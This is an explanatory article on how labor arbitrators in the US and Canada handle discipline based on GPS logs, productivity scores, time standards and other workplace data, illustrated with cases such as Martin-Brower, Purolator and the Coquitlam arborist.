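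An employer could measure the rates of false alerts and missed violations in its own fleet. To estimate false alerts, it can have someone who doesn't know the software's labels review a random sample of flagged clips. To estimate missed violations, it would have to watch footage that the software did not flag, which in Quebec would face Lamy's objection to managers browsing ordinary in-cab recordings. Volunteers could instead drive a set route and pick up phones, mugs and sunglasses at times that an observer writes down. The test would have to use the same software version and settings as the alerts in dispute, and it would cost the employer little more than a few days of wages.

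## Productivity scores and time standards

A productivity score depends on how much work somebody decided to expect, so it can be misleading even if the employer correctly counts every case the worker handles. A warehouse worker who scores 83 percent may have done nothing wrong at any particular moment, whereas a driver accused over a video clip can argue about what happened at the moment it shows.

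### From cases picked to a percentage

Most warehouse scores start with a standard time, the time a trained worker should need for a task at a normal pace. In a traditional time study, an engineer times a worker with a stopwatch, applies a rating to correct for how fast the worker seemed to be going, and adds an allowance for fatigue, personal needs and small unavoidable delays.

In a hypothetical warehouse, an engineer finds that a worker takes 20 seconds to move a case from the shelf to a pallet. She judges that he is working 25 percent faster than normal, so she raises the time to 25 seconds. A 20 percent allowance brings it to 30 seconds a case, or 120 cases an hour.

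Another worker picks 700 cases in a shift. At 120 an hour, the standard allows 5.83 hours for those cases, which are his earned hours. The company divides earned hours by hours worked, so if he worked seven hours, his score is 83 percent. But if he spent one of those hours waiting for someone to refill empty shelves, and the company's rules exclude that kind of delay, his score is based on six hours and rises to 97 percent. If the target is 95 percent, excluding about 52 minutes of delay would be enough for him to pass.

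An hour's delay counts against a worker if nobody logs it. Some systems rely on the worker to enter a delay code at a terminal, or on a supervisor to approve one, and a worker who doesn't know the code gets no credit for the delay. A union that suspects this happened should ask for the delay log and for records of stock shortages and equipment breakdowns, which would show a delay that nobody entered.

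The score also depends on the engineer's opinion of how hard the first worker was working. If she had judged that worker to be only 15 percent faster than normal, the same stopwatch reading would have given 27.6 seconds a case, or about 130 cases an hour. The second worker's 700 cases would then be worth 5.37 hours, and his score over seven hours would be 77 percent.

Warehouse software can also calculate a separate standard for each order based on travel distance, case weight and shelf height. That is fairer than a single rate when one worker gets sacks of flour and another gets paper cups. But an outdated floor plan or product weight will distort the standard for everyone who picks that order.

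### What the employer has to prove

An employer that disciplines a worker over a score normally has to show that the standard was reasonable, that the worker knew about it, that managers applied it evenly, that the data was accurate, and that the worker had been warned he could lose his job. In Canada these requirements owe much to the 1965 *KVP* award, which concerned rules that an employer introduces without the union's agreement. In the United States, Daugherty's tests include most of the same requirements.

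Reasonableness is the hardest of these to judge from outside. *Arbitration of Wage Incentives*, a National Academy of Arbitrators paper, argues that when an employer dismisses someone as incompetent, the arbitrator should ask whether the assigned task was reasonable and feasible, often using a time study and a comparison with other tasks. A simpler check is how many co-workers meet the standard. If 45 of 50 do, a union will struggle to call it unreasonable, but if only 12 do, the employer has to explain why most of its staff fall short. Even a high pass rate can hide a problem if everyone who fails works in the same part of the building.

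A productivity score depends on accurate figures for the work available as well as the work done. Postal managers use a "percent to standard" figure, which compares the time a letter carrier takes to sort the day's mail with a standard of 18 letters or 8 flats (large envelopes and magazines) a minute. In an example from Letter Carrier Connection, which takes the union's side, a carrier spends 187 minutes sorting mail for which the standard allows 167 minutes, and so is 12 percent slower than the standard. A supervisor enters the mail volume used in the calculation. If the supervisor understates the volume by 10 percent, the allowed time drops to about 150 minutes and the same carrier appears 24 percent slower than the standard.

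A standard can also fail because of how the employer introduced it. The British Columbia government's liquor warehouse in Delta disciplined several workers for "downtime" between picks, at the start of a shift and around breaks. Their union, BCGEU, reported in *Clarification and next steps re productivity monitoring policy arbitration decision* that an arbitrator had found the warehouse's monitoring policy in breach of the *KVP* requirements and the province's privacy law for public bodies. The union concluded that the discipline was based on unlawfully obtained evidence, and it planned to ask the employer to cancel all the discipline.

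The arbitrator told the employer to fix the breaches in consultation with the union but did not write a new policy, so the union advised its members to keep following the existing one and take no more than three minutes a pick. A ruling like this can protect workers whom the employer has already disciplined, but the employer may be able to use the same data against them once it corrects its notice and rules.

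### Unwilling or unable

Canadian arbitrators distinguish between a worker who could meet the standard but doesn't and a worker who can't. The first is guilty of misconduct, which they call culpable, and the employer can use warnings and suspensions under the *Wm. Scott* approach. The second has done nothing to deserve punishment. The employer may still end the employment, but it has to meet the Edith Cavell criteria, which take their name from a 1982 British Columbia award by arbitrator Hope involving a private hospital. The employer must:

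- define the level of performance it requires;
- show that it communicated this standard to the worker;
- show that it gave reasonable supervision and instruction, and a reasonable opportunity to meet the standard;
- prove that the worker is unable to meet the standard, to the point of being incapable of doing the job, and that it made reasonable efforts to find other work within the worker's ability;
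- show that it gave reasonable warning that failure could lead to dismissal.

An arbitrator can't tell from a score alone which approach to use. A picker who spends an hour of the shift talking and a picker with a bad shoulder may both score 83 percent. If the underlying timestamps show a steady pace all day, slightly below standard, the worker may well be unable to go faster. If they show a normal pace with long gaps, the worker was either taking breaks or waiting for something, and the delay records may show which.

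### Thirty-one years at Martin-Brower

The choice between the two approaches was central to a case at Martin-Brower's distribution center in Delta, British Columbia. (The company's Alberta operation dismissed the driver who blamed Samsara.) HR Reporter's *Fired over productivity targets, 30-year warehouse worker back at work* describes the award, which arbitrator Cathy Knapp issued on April 30, 2026.

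The company had introduced engineered standards for picking and loading years earlier. Workers had to reach 95 percent, measured monthly, but the company did not enforce this consistently until May 2024. The grievor had Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers in the cold, and he bid almost exclusively for work in dry goods, the warmest of the warehouse's three zones. He met the standards in two of the next nine months. He had worked there for more than 31 years when the company dismissed him on February 10, 2025, after a series of warnings and suspensions.

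Knapp found that the employee could meet the standards, so his failures were culpable and the company was right to use progressive discipline. She did not let the company argue afterwards that the case was about incapacity, because it had treated the matter as discipline throughout.

None of the company's six disciplinary letters had warned him that he could lose his job for missing the standard. The company offered training only after each disciplinary meeting, and it treated a sarcastic remark of his as a refusal. The collective agreement allowed managers to skip or repeat steps depending on the circumstances, but they testified that they moved everyone through the steps in the same way for consistency. They gave no weight to his seniority or his two good months. Knapp called this "pro forma" approach flawed.

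The managers had some reason to think that consistency would protect them. Under both *Wm. Scott* and Daugherty's tests, arbitrators consider whether the employer treated other workers the same way, and a manager who makes exceptions encourages the next grievor to ask for one. But arbitrators expect only similar cases to be treated alike, and a worker who has just met the target is not in the same position as one who never has. The company can therefore apply the standard evenly without imposing penalties automatically.

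The company also knew why he avoided the colder zones, but it never held the detailed discussion with the union needed to explore accommodation (changes to the job to suit his condition). He was partly at fault because he had turned down heated gloves and contributed little to finding a solution, which Knapp called unacceptable.

She held that dismissal was excessive, mainly because the company had kept escalating the discipline after he had twice met the standards. She substituted a two-day suspension and ordered the company to reinstate him and make him whole, which normally means paying lost wages, here for more than 14 months. He also got a return-to-work meeting, three months to build up speed before the company could hold him strictly to the standards, and full retraining, including on a warehouse kiosk that he found difficult. "Long service, however, is not a free pass," she wrote.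 HR Law Canada's *Warehouse worker on retirement transition plan reinstated after being fired* (2026), apparently about the same award, describes the employer's use of the standards as mechanical.

Knapp's reported reasons don't depend on any error in the scores. The company seems to have lost because of how its managers used them. The worker's two good months may not show that he could meet the standard when he tried, because scores vary for reasons unrelated to effort, such as the mix of orders. Suppose a worker's true average is 92 percent and his monthly scores vary around it with a standard deviation of three points. He will reach the 95 percent standard in about one month out of six, and he has about a 43 percent chance of reaching it at least twice in nine months without changing his effort.

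On their own, two passes in nine are therefore weak evidence that the worker was capable or that discipline was working. Knapp may well have had better evidence about what he could do. An employer that wants to prove capability should show that the worker passed for several months in a row, or that the slow months contain long unexplained gaps.

### Repair times that only guide managers

Some employers collect performance figures but insist that the figures are not standards. The US Postal Service said this about its mechanics' figures, and an arbitrator held it to that position.

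In June 1998 the Postal Service sent its more than 300 vehicle garages a new inspection program with an estimated repair time for each type of inspection. A basic inspection of an administrative vehicle was supposed to take an hour and a half, and a fuller inspection two hours. The American Postal Workers Union (APWU) objected that mechanics had to do more work in the same time or less. It argued that the estimates were work standards, and that the Postal Service could not change them without notifying the union.

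The Postal Service replied that managers used the estimates only to schedule the day's work. Its own witnesses disagreed about discipline. Wayne Corey, who managed vehicle operations, testified that a "habitual offender" could be disciplined. John Dockins, from contract administration, said that a job that ran over was a "red flag" for managers to look into. They might find a mechanical problem, a need for training, or a mechanic taking excessive breaks, and only a cause like excessive breaks could justify discipline.

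In *United States Postal Service and American Postal Workers Union*, Das (2009) accepted Dockins's account as the official position. The union had not proved that the Postal Service had ever disciplined a mechanic for exceeding an estimate. Its two examples, from Mississippi and California, were hearsay and inconclusive. Das found that the Postal Service had not needed to give notice of the estimates because they did not directly relate to wages, hours or working conditions. He denied the union's appeal.

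He then wrote that the Postal Service "cannot have it both ways." Because it had called the estimates a scheduling tool, it could not discipline a mechanic for failing to meet one, whether once or repeatedly. It also could not use them to judge a mechanic's pace or routinely require mechanics to explain every overrun. APWU's *Vehicle Maintenance Estimated Repair Times Cannot Be Used for Discipline* presents these limits as a victory, and they probably mattered more to mechanics than the notice would have. The award came almost 11 years after the union's appeal.

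The union's motor vehicle director testified that managers at one garage had told mechanics to leave the comment box on the work order empty. Mechanics used the box to explain why a job had taken longer than expected. Without an explanation, the work order doesn't distinguish a delay caused by a seized bolt from a long coffee break, just as the picker's hour of waiting looks like slow work if nobody logs it. The testimony would have mattered more if it had been better supported.

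Das relied heavily on what the Postal Service had said in that case, so the award doesn't prevent an employer from disciplining workers under a measure that it openly treats as a performance standard. He distinguished several earlier postal awards on that ground. The Postal Service recognized its mail-sorting standards as the minimum acceptable performance for letter carriers and used them for discipline as well as route design. In a 1986 case, operators of letter-sorting machines also faced discipline if they fell below a set level of proficiency.

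### Letter carriers and the projected day

Letter carriers have had similar disputes over software that predicts how long their work should take. NALC's *M Document Summaries* lists a 1977 settlement in which the Postal Service agreed that there was no standard walking speed or set pace. In another settlement that year, it agreed not to use one-day mail counts for discipline. In 1983, it accepted that estimates from an early workload program should not be the basis for a formal discussion of a carrier's efficiency, and said an actual count of the mail was a better measure.

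The later settlements are a little weaker than a 1979 agreement, under which that early program could not be "the basis" for disciplining a carrier who failed to meet minimum standards. The Postal Record's *Contract Talk* (2020) quotes a 2001 settlement under which three newer systems could not be the "sole basis" for discipline. A 2007 settlement used similar wording for the Delivery Operations Information System (DOIS), which projects a carrier's daily workload, and a 2011 settlement extended it to any similar tool management might develop. The word "sole" lets a manager use a projection alongside other evidence, as the UPS contract does with tracking data.

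The Postal Service's Handbook M-39 forbids disciplining carriers for failing to meet standards except for "unsatisfactory effort," which must rest on documented, unacceptable conduct that caused the failure. A manager therefore has to record what the carrier did, such as leaving the sorting case to chat, and show that it made the mail take longer. As with stationary events, the software can give a manager a reason to look, but someone still has to observe the carrier.

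A change the Postal Service announced in 2020 shows why the carriers want this protection. It cut the time DOIS allows for delivering a parcel from 90 seconds to 60. On a route with 80 parcels, the projected day becomes 40 minutes shorter, and a carrier who works exactly as before appears to be 40 minutes slow. The Postal Service may have had good data for the new figure, but the carrier's score would have dropped either way.

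### Dismissals that arbitrators upheld

Employers win some of these cases. The drugstore chain Rite Aid prohibited workers from deliberately restricting production, with a written reprimand for the first violation and dismissal for the second. It reprimanded Bupp, an employee of about seven years, in November 1983 and dismissed her after a second incident in January 1984. The arbitrator upheld the dismissal, finding that she had long refused to give a "fair day's work."

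The union challenged the award in federal court, arguing that the arbitrator had relied on production quotas that were not in the contract. The judge, Conaboy (1985), disagreed in *Teamsters Local Union No. 776 v. Rite Aid Corp*. He thought the case was about deliberately slow work, not a fixed number, and noted that a worker who repeatedly produces less than 70 percent of what the average employee can do burdens her co-workers. Comparing her with the average employee depends much less on an engineer's judgment than a 95 percent target does, because an error of five or six points in the standard would not close a gap that large.

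The arbitrator inferred intent partly from the fact that she sometimes worked extremely well, which he took as a sign that she was loafing the rest of the time. Judge Conaboy called the inference "utterly rational." The inference is stronger when a worker's good days are far above the bad ones than when the worker hovers around a target. But the union also said that she had a shoulder injury and a bladder infection, either of which can cause good and bad days without any change in effort. The judge observed that the union had mentioned these problems almost as an afterthought.

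He still declined to endorse the award, because Bupp had also filed a grievance over the November reprimand and that grievance was pending before another arbitrator. If that reprimand were overturned, the January incident would be her first violation, not her second. Rite Aid pointed to an earlier written warning from October, but the judge found it so informal and ambiguous that she would not have understood it as a formal warning. He denied the company's motion for judgment and closed the case, leaving the union free to reopen it after a ruling on the first grievance.

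It is harder to find a publicly available US award that upholds a warehouse worker's dismissal solely on a percentage score against an engineered time standard. Rite Aid is the nearest example, but it depended on the worker's intent as well as her output. Its outcome differed from Martin-Brower's partly because workers had notice from the rule that a second reprimand would lead to dismissal, and partly because supervisors had repeatedly spoken to her about her pace.

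Attendance points are a simpler kind of score. In a case that Bloomberg Law reported in March 2026, the transit company Transdev dismissed a mechanic for lateness and absences under a points system in its collective agreement. The union argued that clerical errors had affected his counts of late arrivals and points. Arbitrator Dinah Wagner found that the mechanic had legitimately accumulated enough points for dismissal and denied the grievance.

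Points are easier to defend than productivity percentages for two reasons. When the system is in the collective agreement, as at Transdev, the union has already accepted the standard, so the employer doesn't have to prove that it is reasonable. Each point also has a date, which either side can check against a time clock or a doctor's note. If dismissal requires 12 points, the union has to disprove five when a worker has 16, but only one when he has exactly 12. A productivity percentage can't be checked entry by entry in this way, because a mistake in the standard affects every hour of every shift.

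### Scores that a model produces

No published labor arbitration award appears to have reviewed a productivity score made by machine learning yet. Martin-Brower used engineered standards, and the postal cases concerned estimates and projections that managers could explain in ordinary terms. The Houston teachers' scores came from a complex statistical model, but the teachers challenged them in federal court. The New York Times grievances could lead to an award about software benchmarks, though the measurement tool at issue may not use a trained model.

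An arbitrator who does get such a case will find a different kind of standard from the one an engineer sets. An engineer works out how long a task should take and records the timings, the rating and the allowance on a study sheet. A model trained on past shifts instead predicts how long the task usually takes, based on whoever was working. If the company sets the target near that prediction, a large share of its staff will miss it even when everybody works reasonably hard.

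Retraining can also raise the target without anyone deciding to raise it. Suppose five workers pick 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 cases an hour. The average is 120, and a 95 percent target is 114, so the two slowest fail. If the company dismisses them and retrains the model on data from the three who remain, the average becomes 130 and the target rises to 123.5. The worker who picks 120 now fails, although her pace is the same and she scored 100 percent before.

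Under *KVP*, the company would have to show that she knew the new target before it enforced it and that the target was reasonable. It could show that she knew by announcing each change in advance. Showing that the target was reasonable would be harder, because the model's figures describe only how fast the remaining workers are. The company would need separate evidence, such as a time study, that a person can keep up that pace through a full shift.

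## The employer's investigation and the choice of penalty

A manager who receives a GPS report, an AI alert or a low score still has to decide whether the worker did something wrong and what to do about it. Arbitrators review both decisions. They generally expect the employer, before any discipline, to tell the worker the allegation, show them the data, listen to their explanation and check it. A union representative should attend the interview if the law or the collective agreement provides for one. At the hearing, somebody who took part in the decision should be able to explain the reasons for it.

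US and Canadian arbitrators treat a flawed investigation differently. Many US arbitrators regard a fair investigation as part of just cause, as Daugherty did in his seven tests, so an employer can prove misconduct and still lose some or all of the case. Canadian arbitrators decide the facts afresh at the hearing. They tend to treat a poor investigation as a reason to doubt the employer's evidence or reduce the penalty, unless the agreement required a step that the employer skipped.

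### The timesheet at Cavendish Manor

In February 2025, Cavendish Manor Retirement Home in Niagara Falls, Ontario, dismissed the dietary aide who had entered regular hours for three days she had not worked. It did not ask her about the entries or give her a chance to explain them, although she worked about 15 more shifts after it discovered them.

She explained that January 1 was a statutory holiday and that January 2 and 3 were days off in lieu of earlier holidays she had worked, so the home owed her pay for all three. Her supervisor had approved the days off by text message, with a thumbs-up emoji, and the posted schedule assigned other people to her shifts. Nobody had taught her how to record such days. The home's president testified that she should have used the "in lieu" column, but the instructions on the sheet were not to fill out other columns. She said she entered her normal hours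 because the home had previously been late in paying her for lieu days.

A payroll program that compared timesheets with the schedule would have flagged all three days, and the comparison would have been accurate. But the program would probably not have read the text messages containing the approval that explained the entries.

According to HR Law Canada, the arbitrator wrote that the home's failure to discuss the alleged fraud with her "demonstrates its contempt for the truth." The president had little first-hand knowledge of the facts. The home did not call the supervisor who had approved the days off or the accountant who helped with payroll, and the arbitrator inferred that their testimony would not have supported its case. He also thought fraud implausible because only two dietary aides worked each shift, so somebody would have quickly noticed a false claim.

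Achkar Law's *Time Theft Allegations Are Risky* concludes that an employer alleging dishonesty needs clear evidence of an intent to defraud, and that an honest or careless mistake isn't enough. The aide did not want her job back, so the arbitrator awarded her $3,497, the five weeks' pay that Ontario law guarantees as a minimum. An interview would still have been worth arranging, because she earned about $700 a week and reinstatement with back pay at the end of August would have cost the home roughly $18,000.

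### A charge the worker can answer

A driver accused only of "stealing time" has little to respond to. If the employer instead says the van was stopped on a certain street from 2:10 to 2:57 p.m. on March 4, the driver can look for a receipt, a text message or a customer who remembers the visit.

Arbitrator Shianne Scott ruled against two US employers that had been too vague, though neither case depended on machine records. In September 2025, Bloomberg Law reported that she had found that Multnomah County in Oregon denied due process to a worker accused of discriminatory behavior. The county had not provided its final report in time before suspending the worker, and its case was not specific enough. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law reported that Scott had also ruled against Kaiser Permanente Northwest, which had dismissed a technician mainly on hearsay from people it did not identify, without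 first giving him specific information about the alleged violations. An employer that cites an AI alert but withholds the clip puts a worker in much the same position.

Before a US public employer dismisses an employee who has a legal right to the job, it must give the employee notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. The Supreme Court held in its 1985 *Loudermill* decision that the Constitution requires these steps.

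Flaws of this kind do not always lead arbitrators to overturn discipline. In *Darling v. Las Vegas Valley Water District* (December 11, 2025), a manager looked up one vehicle, and the review grew to cover four months of records. District policy required requests for GPS data to go through human resources. The interview notice was vague, and the district dropped some of its allegations. The arbitrator still denied the supervisor's grievance, although a subordinate was reinstated.

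Such flaws should count according to the harm they did. Requiring managers to request records through human resources stops them from browsing the records of people they dislike, so a breach is most serious when the manager had no good reason to look. A vague notice does the most damage if the interview ends before the worker has seen the data, and the employer can repair the damage by adjourning for a few days. An employer that drops an allegation after hearing the worker's answer has probably checked that answer, but one that drops it just before arbitration may not have checked until then.

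### Questions before the evidence

An interviewer can show the worker the evidence at the start or ask open questions first. The Toronto Transit Commission (TTC) asked questions first when it interviewed Patrick Plummer, who walked sections of subway track looking for hazards. After two complaints about him in 2020, its investigators followed him on six days. The evidence came from people, but GPS data would have raised the same issues.

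Harris (2026), the arbitrator, describes the interview of February 1, 2021. Managers first asked Plummer about his general habits, and he said that he ran errands only on breaks or at lunch. They then told him that investigators had seen him spend a total of three hours and 40 minutes at his mother's home on four of the six days, shop for groceries and, once, sit in his parked car for 90 minutes. He replied that if someone had seen him doing these things, "then it must be true." The TTC dismissed him at the end of the meeting.

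The order of questions let the TTC compare Plummer's general account with the specific evidence and still gave him a chance to answer that evidence. His work partner attended for the union. At the hearing, Lindon Badenoch, the supervisor who had signed the dismissal letter, explained his reasons and vouched for his notes of the interview, though by then he remembered little beyond what they recorded. The human resources officer who also took notes did not testify, but Plummer agreed that hers were "pretty much accurate."

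The TTC could have acted sooner. Its investigators had finished their report 68 days before the interview, and at the hearing Plummer could not remember what he did on the days in question. His main defense was that he had permission, which surveillance could not prove or disprove. He said that Badenoch had said he didn't care where the track patrollers were as long as he could reach them, and that a foreman had asked Plummer not to wait around the yard. Badenoch denied giving any such permission. Harris upheld the dismissal on May 28, 2026, more than five years after it happened.

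Asking employees for their account first can also lead to an additional charge of dishonesty. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Arena operators fired for time theft*, one of two operators said he had never left a shift early. The other recalled leaving early once, after a leak covered him in oil. Video showed both men leaving early, once by 52 minutes, and the employer dismissed them for time theft and for dishonesty during the investigation.

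A denial made before the worker has seen the recording proves little, as with the Metro cashier, but one that continues afterward is much better evidence of dishonesty. An employer that questions a worker before showing the recording should therefore show it and ask again, as SYSCO did with the driver who thought he always stopped at stop signs.

### The right to a union representative

In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1975 *Weingarten* decision gives unionized private-sector employees the right to a union representative at an investigatory interview that they reasonably fear could lead to discipline. The employee has to ask for one, and the employer can then agree, cancel the interview, or let the employee choose between continuing alone and having no interview. The right does not cover a meeting held only to announce a decision the employer has already made.

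A representative who knows the workplace can be particularly useful when the evidence comes from a machine. A steward may know that every van loses its signal at a certain dock, or that workers in one department share a login. The worker may be too alarmed to think of such explanations when first shown the log.

Arbitrators can require more than *Weingarten* does. In a case reported in August 2025, ProFinance Federal Credit Union proved that an employee had submitted an expense report for bogus mileage, intending to collect the money. But the credit union had decided to dismiss her before the discharge meeting, where she asked twice for a representative and did not get one. According to Bloomberg Law, arbitrator Lee Hornberger held that ProFinance had denied her due process in breach of the collective agreement, and he granted the grievance in part.

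Under federal labor law, the credit union might have argued that a meeting to announce a decision needs no representative. In arbitration, making that argument comes close to admitting that nothing the employee said could have changed the result. Cavendish Manor also decided without listening. Unlike Cavendish Manor, though, ProFinance had fraud to prove, so its employee could not expect a complete victory.

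In Canada, the right to a representative usually comes from the collective agreement, and the consequences of a breach vary widely. In one case, two managers at the Canadian Mental Health Association ignored a worker's rights to advance notice and a steward at both of her interviews. Arbitrator Marguerite Jackson ordered the employer to pay $20,000 in punitive damages, plus lost wages for almost a year, according to Canadian Labour Reporter.

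A Newfoundland and Labrador worker gained much less from the same kind of breach. Canadian HR Reporter's *Theft charges related to clerk's duties handling cash* describes a clerk who faced criminal charges of theft in her previous job. The arbitrator found that her employer had violated her right to representation when it suspended her without pay, but upheld the suspension. A representative could have done little about the charges.

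A worker's conduct at an interview can also outweigh flaws in how the employer ran it. One employer interviewed a worker named Ram about time theft without advance notice, while she was still sick. According to Canadian Labour Reporter, the arbitrator thought this was problematic, but neither Ram nor her steward had objected, and some of her answers were dishonest. The arbitrator upheld a two-day suspension.

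A representative may not be enough if the worker cannot follow the interview. Canadian HR Reporter's *Fired Air Canada worker reinstated after discriminatory discipline process* describes an aircraft electrician who was dismissed for alleged time theft and got his job back because the airline had not accommodated his hearing impairment during the disciplinary process.

### When the data looks conclusive

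Employers usually have to prove more than where somebody was, so an interview can matter even when the data is clear. Employers sometimes argue that it is pointless in such cases, and the argument has some force when the only issue is what happened. Plummer did not dispute the observations, and Ram's flawed interview did not change the finding that she had stolen time. The case of a sorter at the delivery company Purolator in Richmond, British Columbia, shows how much difference an employee's explanation can make.

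After a tip from a lead hand in July 2023, Purolator reviewed three days of video and found that the sorter had been away from his work area for 102 minutes beyond his allowed time. He told managers that he had lined up for water, but the video contradicted this. He also said that he had taken long bathroom breaks, sweated heavily in the heat, and might have inherited his father's bowel disease. He was too embarrassed to say more. Purolator thought he was being evasive and dismissed him on July 27, six days after the tip.

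According to Canadian HR Reporter, the arbitrator accepted that bowel problems had caused two absences of 20 and 25 minutes, which reduced the time he had to answer for from 102 minutes to 57. The arbitrator said the remark about his father should have led the company to ask more questions, because employers have a duty to inquire when a worker hints at a medical condition. The doctor's note about his diabetes and sweating arrived only in September, after the dismissal.

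The cameras had recorded the worker's absences accurately, and Purolator interviewed him but failed to follow up the one answer that mattered. The video gave it good reason to disbelieve another of his answers, and an interviewer who catches a worker in one false statement is likely to discount the rest.

An investigation can also be too narrow even after the worker admits some fault. Bloomberg Law summarizes a case in which the Borough of West Mifflin dismissed a sanitation worker over a confrontation with his supervisor. Arbitrator Robert Creo found that the borough had investigated the worker's conduct but not the supervisor's, and had not interviewed all the eyewitnesses. An investigator would make a similar mistake by exporting the twenty minutes of a log that look bad and leaving out the hour before.

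Interviews are cheap compared with the mistakes they can prevent. Suppose a manager is 95 percent sure that a log proves misconduct, and a wrongful dismissal would cost the employer $60,000 in back pay. The 5 percent chance of error then has an expected cost of $3,000. An interview that takes $100 of staff time pays for itself even if it catches only one such error in thirty.

An employer's investigation can make a sound case stronger. Alsco of Salt Lake City dismissed a worker who had marked invoices as settled without providing the services or getting the customer's signature. Its investigation showed that he had not visited the customer that day, and he admitted he had "messed up." Arbitrator Patricia Vannoy upheld the dismissal, Bloomberg Law reported in January 2026.

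### From proven minutes to a penalty

Even if the employer's investigation was fair and its data correct, the arbitrator still has to decide whether the penalty fits the misconduct. The City of Coquitlam in British Columbia won nearly every factual argument against an arborist, Aidon Pyne, but had to take him back.

The case began in June 2025 with a complaint that a city vehicle had been parked for hours at a condominium complex. The resulting investigation led to two employees who had overstayed their lunch breaks at a city gym, and one of them said he had seen members of the tree crew there. The city then investigated all five crew members. According to Tri-Cities Dispatch's *Coquitlam arborist fired for 29 hours of 'time theft' wins job back*, the city audited the GPS records of Pyne's vehicle from May 1 to October 24 and found long stops at a coffee shop and at a street where he parked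 before going for runs. City work records showed no tree work at either place during those stops.

Pyne had also recorded his lunchtime runs on Strava, a fitness app, and shared some with about 18 followers, including colleagues. A manager passed the posts to the investigators. The Strava records were unusually good corroboration because they came from a separate system that he had switched on himself.

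On 14 days chosen by the city, Pyne's excess breaks came to 1,762 minutes, averaging just over two hours a day. Arbitrator Christopher Foy accepted the full total and found that the lunchtime running was "a sustained premeditated pattern of misconduct" by a former manager whom the city trusted to work unsupervised. Pyne also had a two-day suspension from 2024 for insubordination and confrontational conduct.

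Foy nevertheless found dismissal excessive on August 19, 2026. Pyne had 14 years of service, had told investigators that the amount of time was "unacceptable," and had apologized at the hearing, sincerely in Foy's view. Foy rejected the union's proposed five-day suspension as too lenient. He ordered reinstatement on September 8 without back pay, which cost Pyne about nine months' wages.

The penalties in six cases about unworked time don't follow the number of minutes:

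| Worker | Time at issue | Service and record | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Pacific Kansas City yard helper | 35 minutes, one day | 2 years, two earlier infractions | Admitted it | 15-day suspension |
| Purolator sorter | 57 minutes, three days | About 4 years, one suspension | Apologized | 15-day suspension |
| Martin-Brower driver (Alberta) | Over an hour, plus a missed-lunch claim, one day | 3 years, clean | Blamed the software | Dismissal upheld |
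| First Student van driver | 5 to 7 hours, about three weeks | 16 years | Cited his wife's illness | Reinstated without back pay |
| TTC track patroller | Several hours, six days | 9 years | Thought he had done nothing wrong | Dismissal upheld |
| Coquitlam arborist | 29 hours, 14 days | 14 years, one suspension | Apologized | Reinstated without back pay |

The worker's response seems to predict the outcome better than the amount of time involved. Selden, the Philadelphia sewer supervisor, also fits this pattern. He denied wrongdoing and lost his job despite more than twenty clean years. Aird & Berlis, writing about the Martin-Brower driver, explains such results in terms of trust, since an employer has to rely on people who work alone, and a small breach can have serious consequences. By the same reasoning, a worker who admits the breach gives the arbitrator some reason to expect it won't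 happen again.

Six published cases are too few to establish a rule. Arbitrators may also be more willing to call an apology sincere when they already intend to reinstate the worker. Rewarding admissions also creates a risk for workers whose records are wrong. Until the arbitrator has decided the facts, a driver who truthfully says the tracker was wrong looks just like one who refuses to take responsibility. A worker who can't remember may be tempted to apologize for a figure nobody has checked.

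Dishonesty affects the penalty separately from lost time. The Purolator sorter left early for breaks by a route his supervisors could not see, but he had not falsified any records, so the arbitrator called his conduct misuse of time. The yard helper claimed a full day's pay after leaving 35 minutes early, but said he had skipped his 30-minute lunch and thought this entitled him to go. By his account, he missed about five minutes of work. Arbitrator Cameron found that his conduct was "not a matter of outright time theft."

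### A co-worker's ten days

Another reason Cameron reinstated the yard helper was that the railway had given a colleague a 10-day suspension for the same violation. HR Law Canada's *Inconsistent punishments* quotes Cameron's view that "the identical violation resulted in a huge disparity of discipline."

Cameron replaced the yard helper's dismissal with a 15-day suspension, using his colleague's ten-day suspension as a benchmark. The railway had reasonably argued that the yard helper's early departure was a culminating incident, the last in a series that together justified dismissal, because he had committed two earlier infractions, in 2021 and 2022. Those infractions may explain the extra five days, but they could not explain the difference between a ten-day suspension and dismissal.

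Identical treatment can also be unfair, as Knapp's award against Martin-Brower in British Columbia shows. Managers there had automatically moved everyone through the same steps.

### Old entries and late discipline

Stored data lets an employer discipline people for things that happened months earlier, but many agreements set time limits. At Pan-Oston, a Canadian manufacturer, discipline had to follow within 10 working days of the infraction. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why was an insubordinate worker given his job back?* reports that the company dismissed a relief operator on September 8, 2023 for refusing to fill in a required form. Arbitrator Turtle dated the infraction to August 15. The company argued that the date was August 24, which would have made September 8 the tenth working day, and that each day without the form was a continuing breach. Turtle rejected both arguments, and the operator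 got his job back even though he had been insubordinate.

A clause like Pan-Oston's would exclude most of a four-month GPS review. Under other clauses, the time limit runs from when the employer learns of the misconduct, a date that is hard to establish with stored data. A company could say it learned of a stop when a manager opened the file, and the union could reply that the company had the file all along.

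Long delays can count against an employer in other ways. A chief steward at Ontario Power Generation received a 20-day suspension for time theft after taking a diving course during working hours. Filion Wakely Thorup Angeletti, a law firm, reports that the arbitrator overturned the suspension. The steward represented members of the company's dive team, so the course was union business, and the company had unreasonably waited more than a year to begin discipline.

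Waiting also lets offences accumulate. In a case before the Indiana Court of Appeals (2015), county employees could be discharged for a third minor infraction or a single major one, such as theft. The county did not begin disciplinary proceedings until the end of the third day. It first alleged minor infractions and then discharged the employees for what it said were major ones. The arbitrator found that they had committed no major infractions and raised concerns about due process.

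Under progressive discipline, a worker is meant to get a warning and a chance to improve before the next offence. An employer that opens a log for the first time may find fourteen offences at once, none committed after a warning. Pyne had been taking long coffee breaks for about a year, and the city's vehicles had carried GPS under a 2014 policy. His union could fairly say that he might have stopped if a supervisor had spoken to him in the first month. An employer can fairly answer that Pyne knew how long his breaks were, and that a worker should not need a warning to stop claiming pay for time spent running.

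Checking the data every day would catch bad habits early, but it would also subject every worker to constant monitoring. Coquitlam's policy allowed the city to use GPS data for purposes that included investigating complaints and incidents. That protects most employees from routine scrutiny, but it lets a bad habit grow until somebody complains.

### Searching one person's records

Complete records can make enforcement selective because a long enough search will turn up something against almost anyone. Suppose a typical worker overstays a break by more than five minutes on one day in twenty. A manager who checks a single day has a 5 percent chance of finding a violation. A manager who checks four months, or about 80 working days, has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one and finds four on average. If the manager searches only the records of a worker who files grievances, only that worker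 will appear to be an offender.

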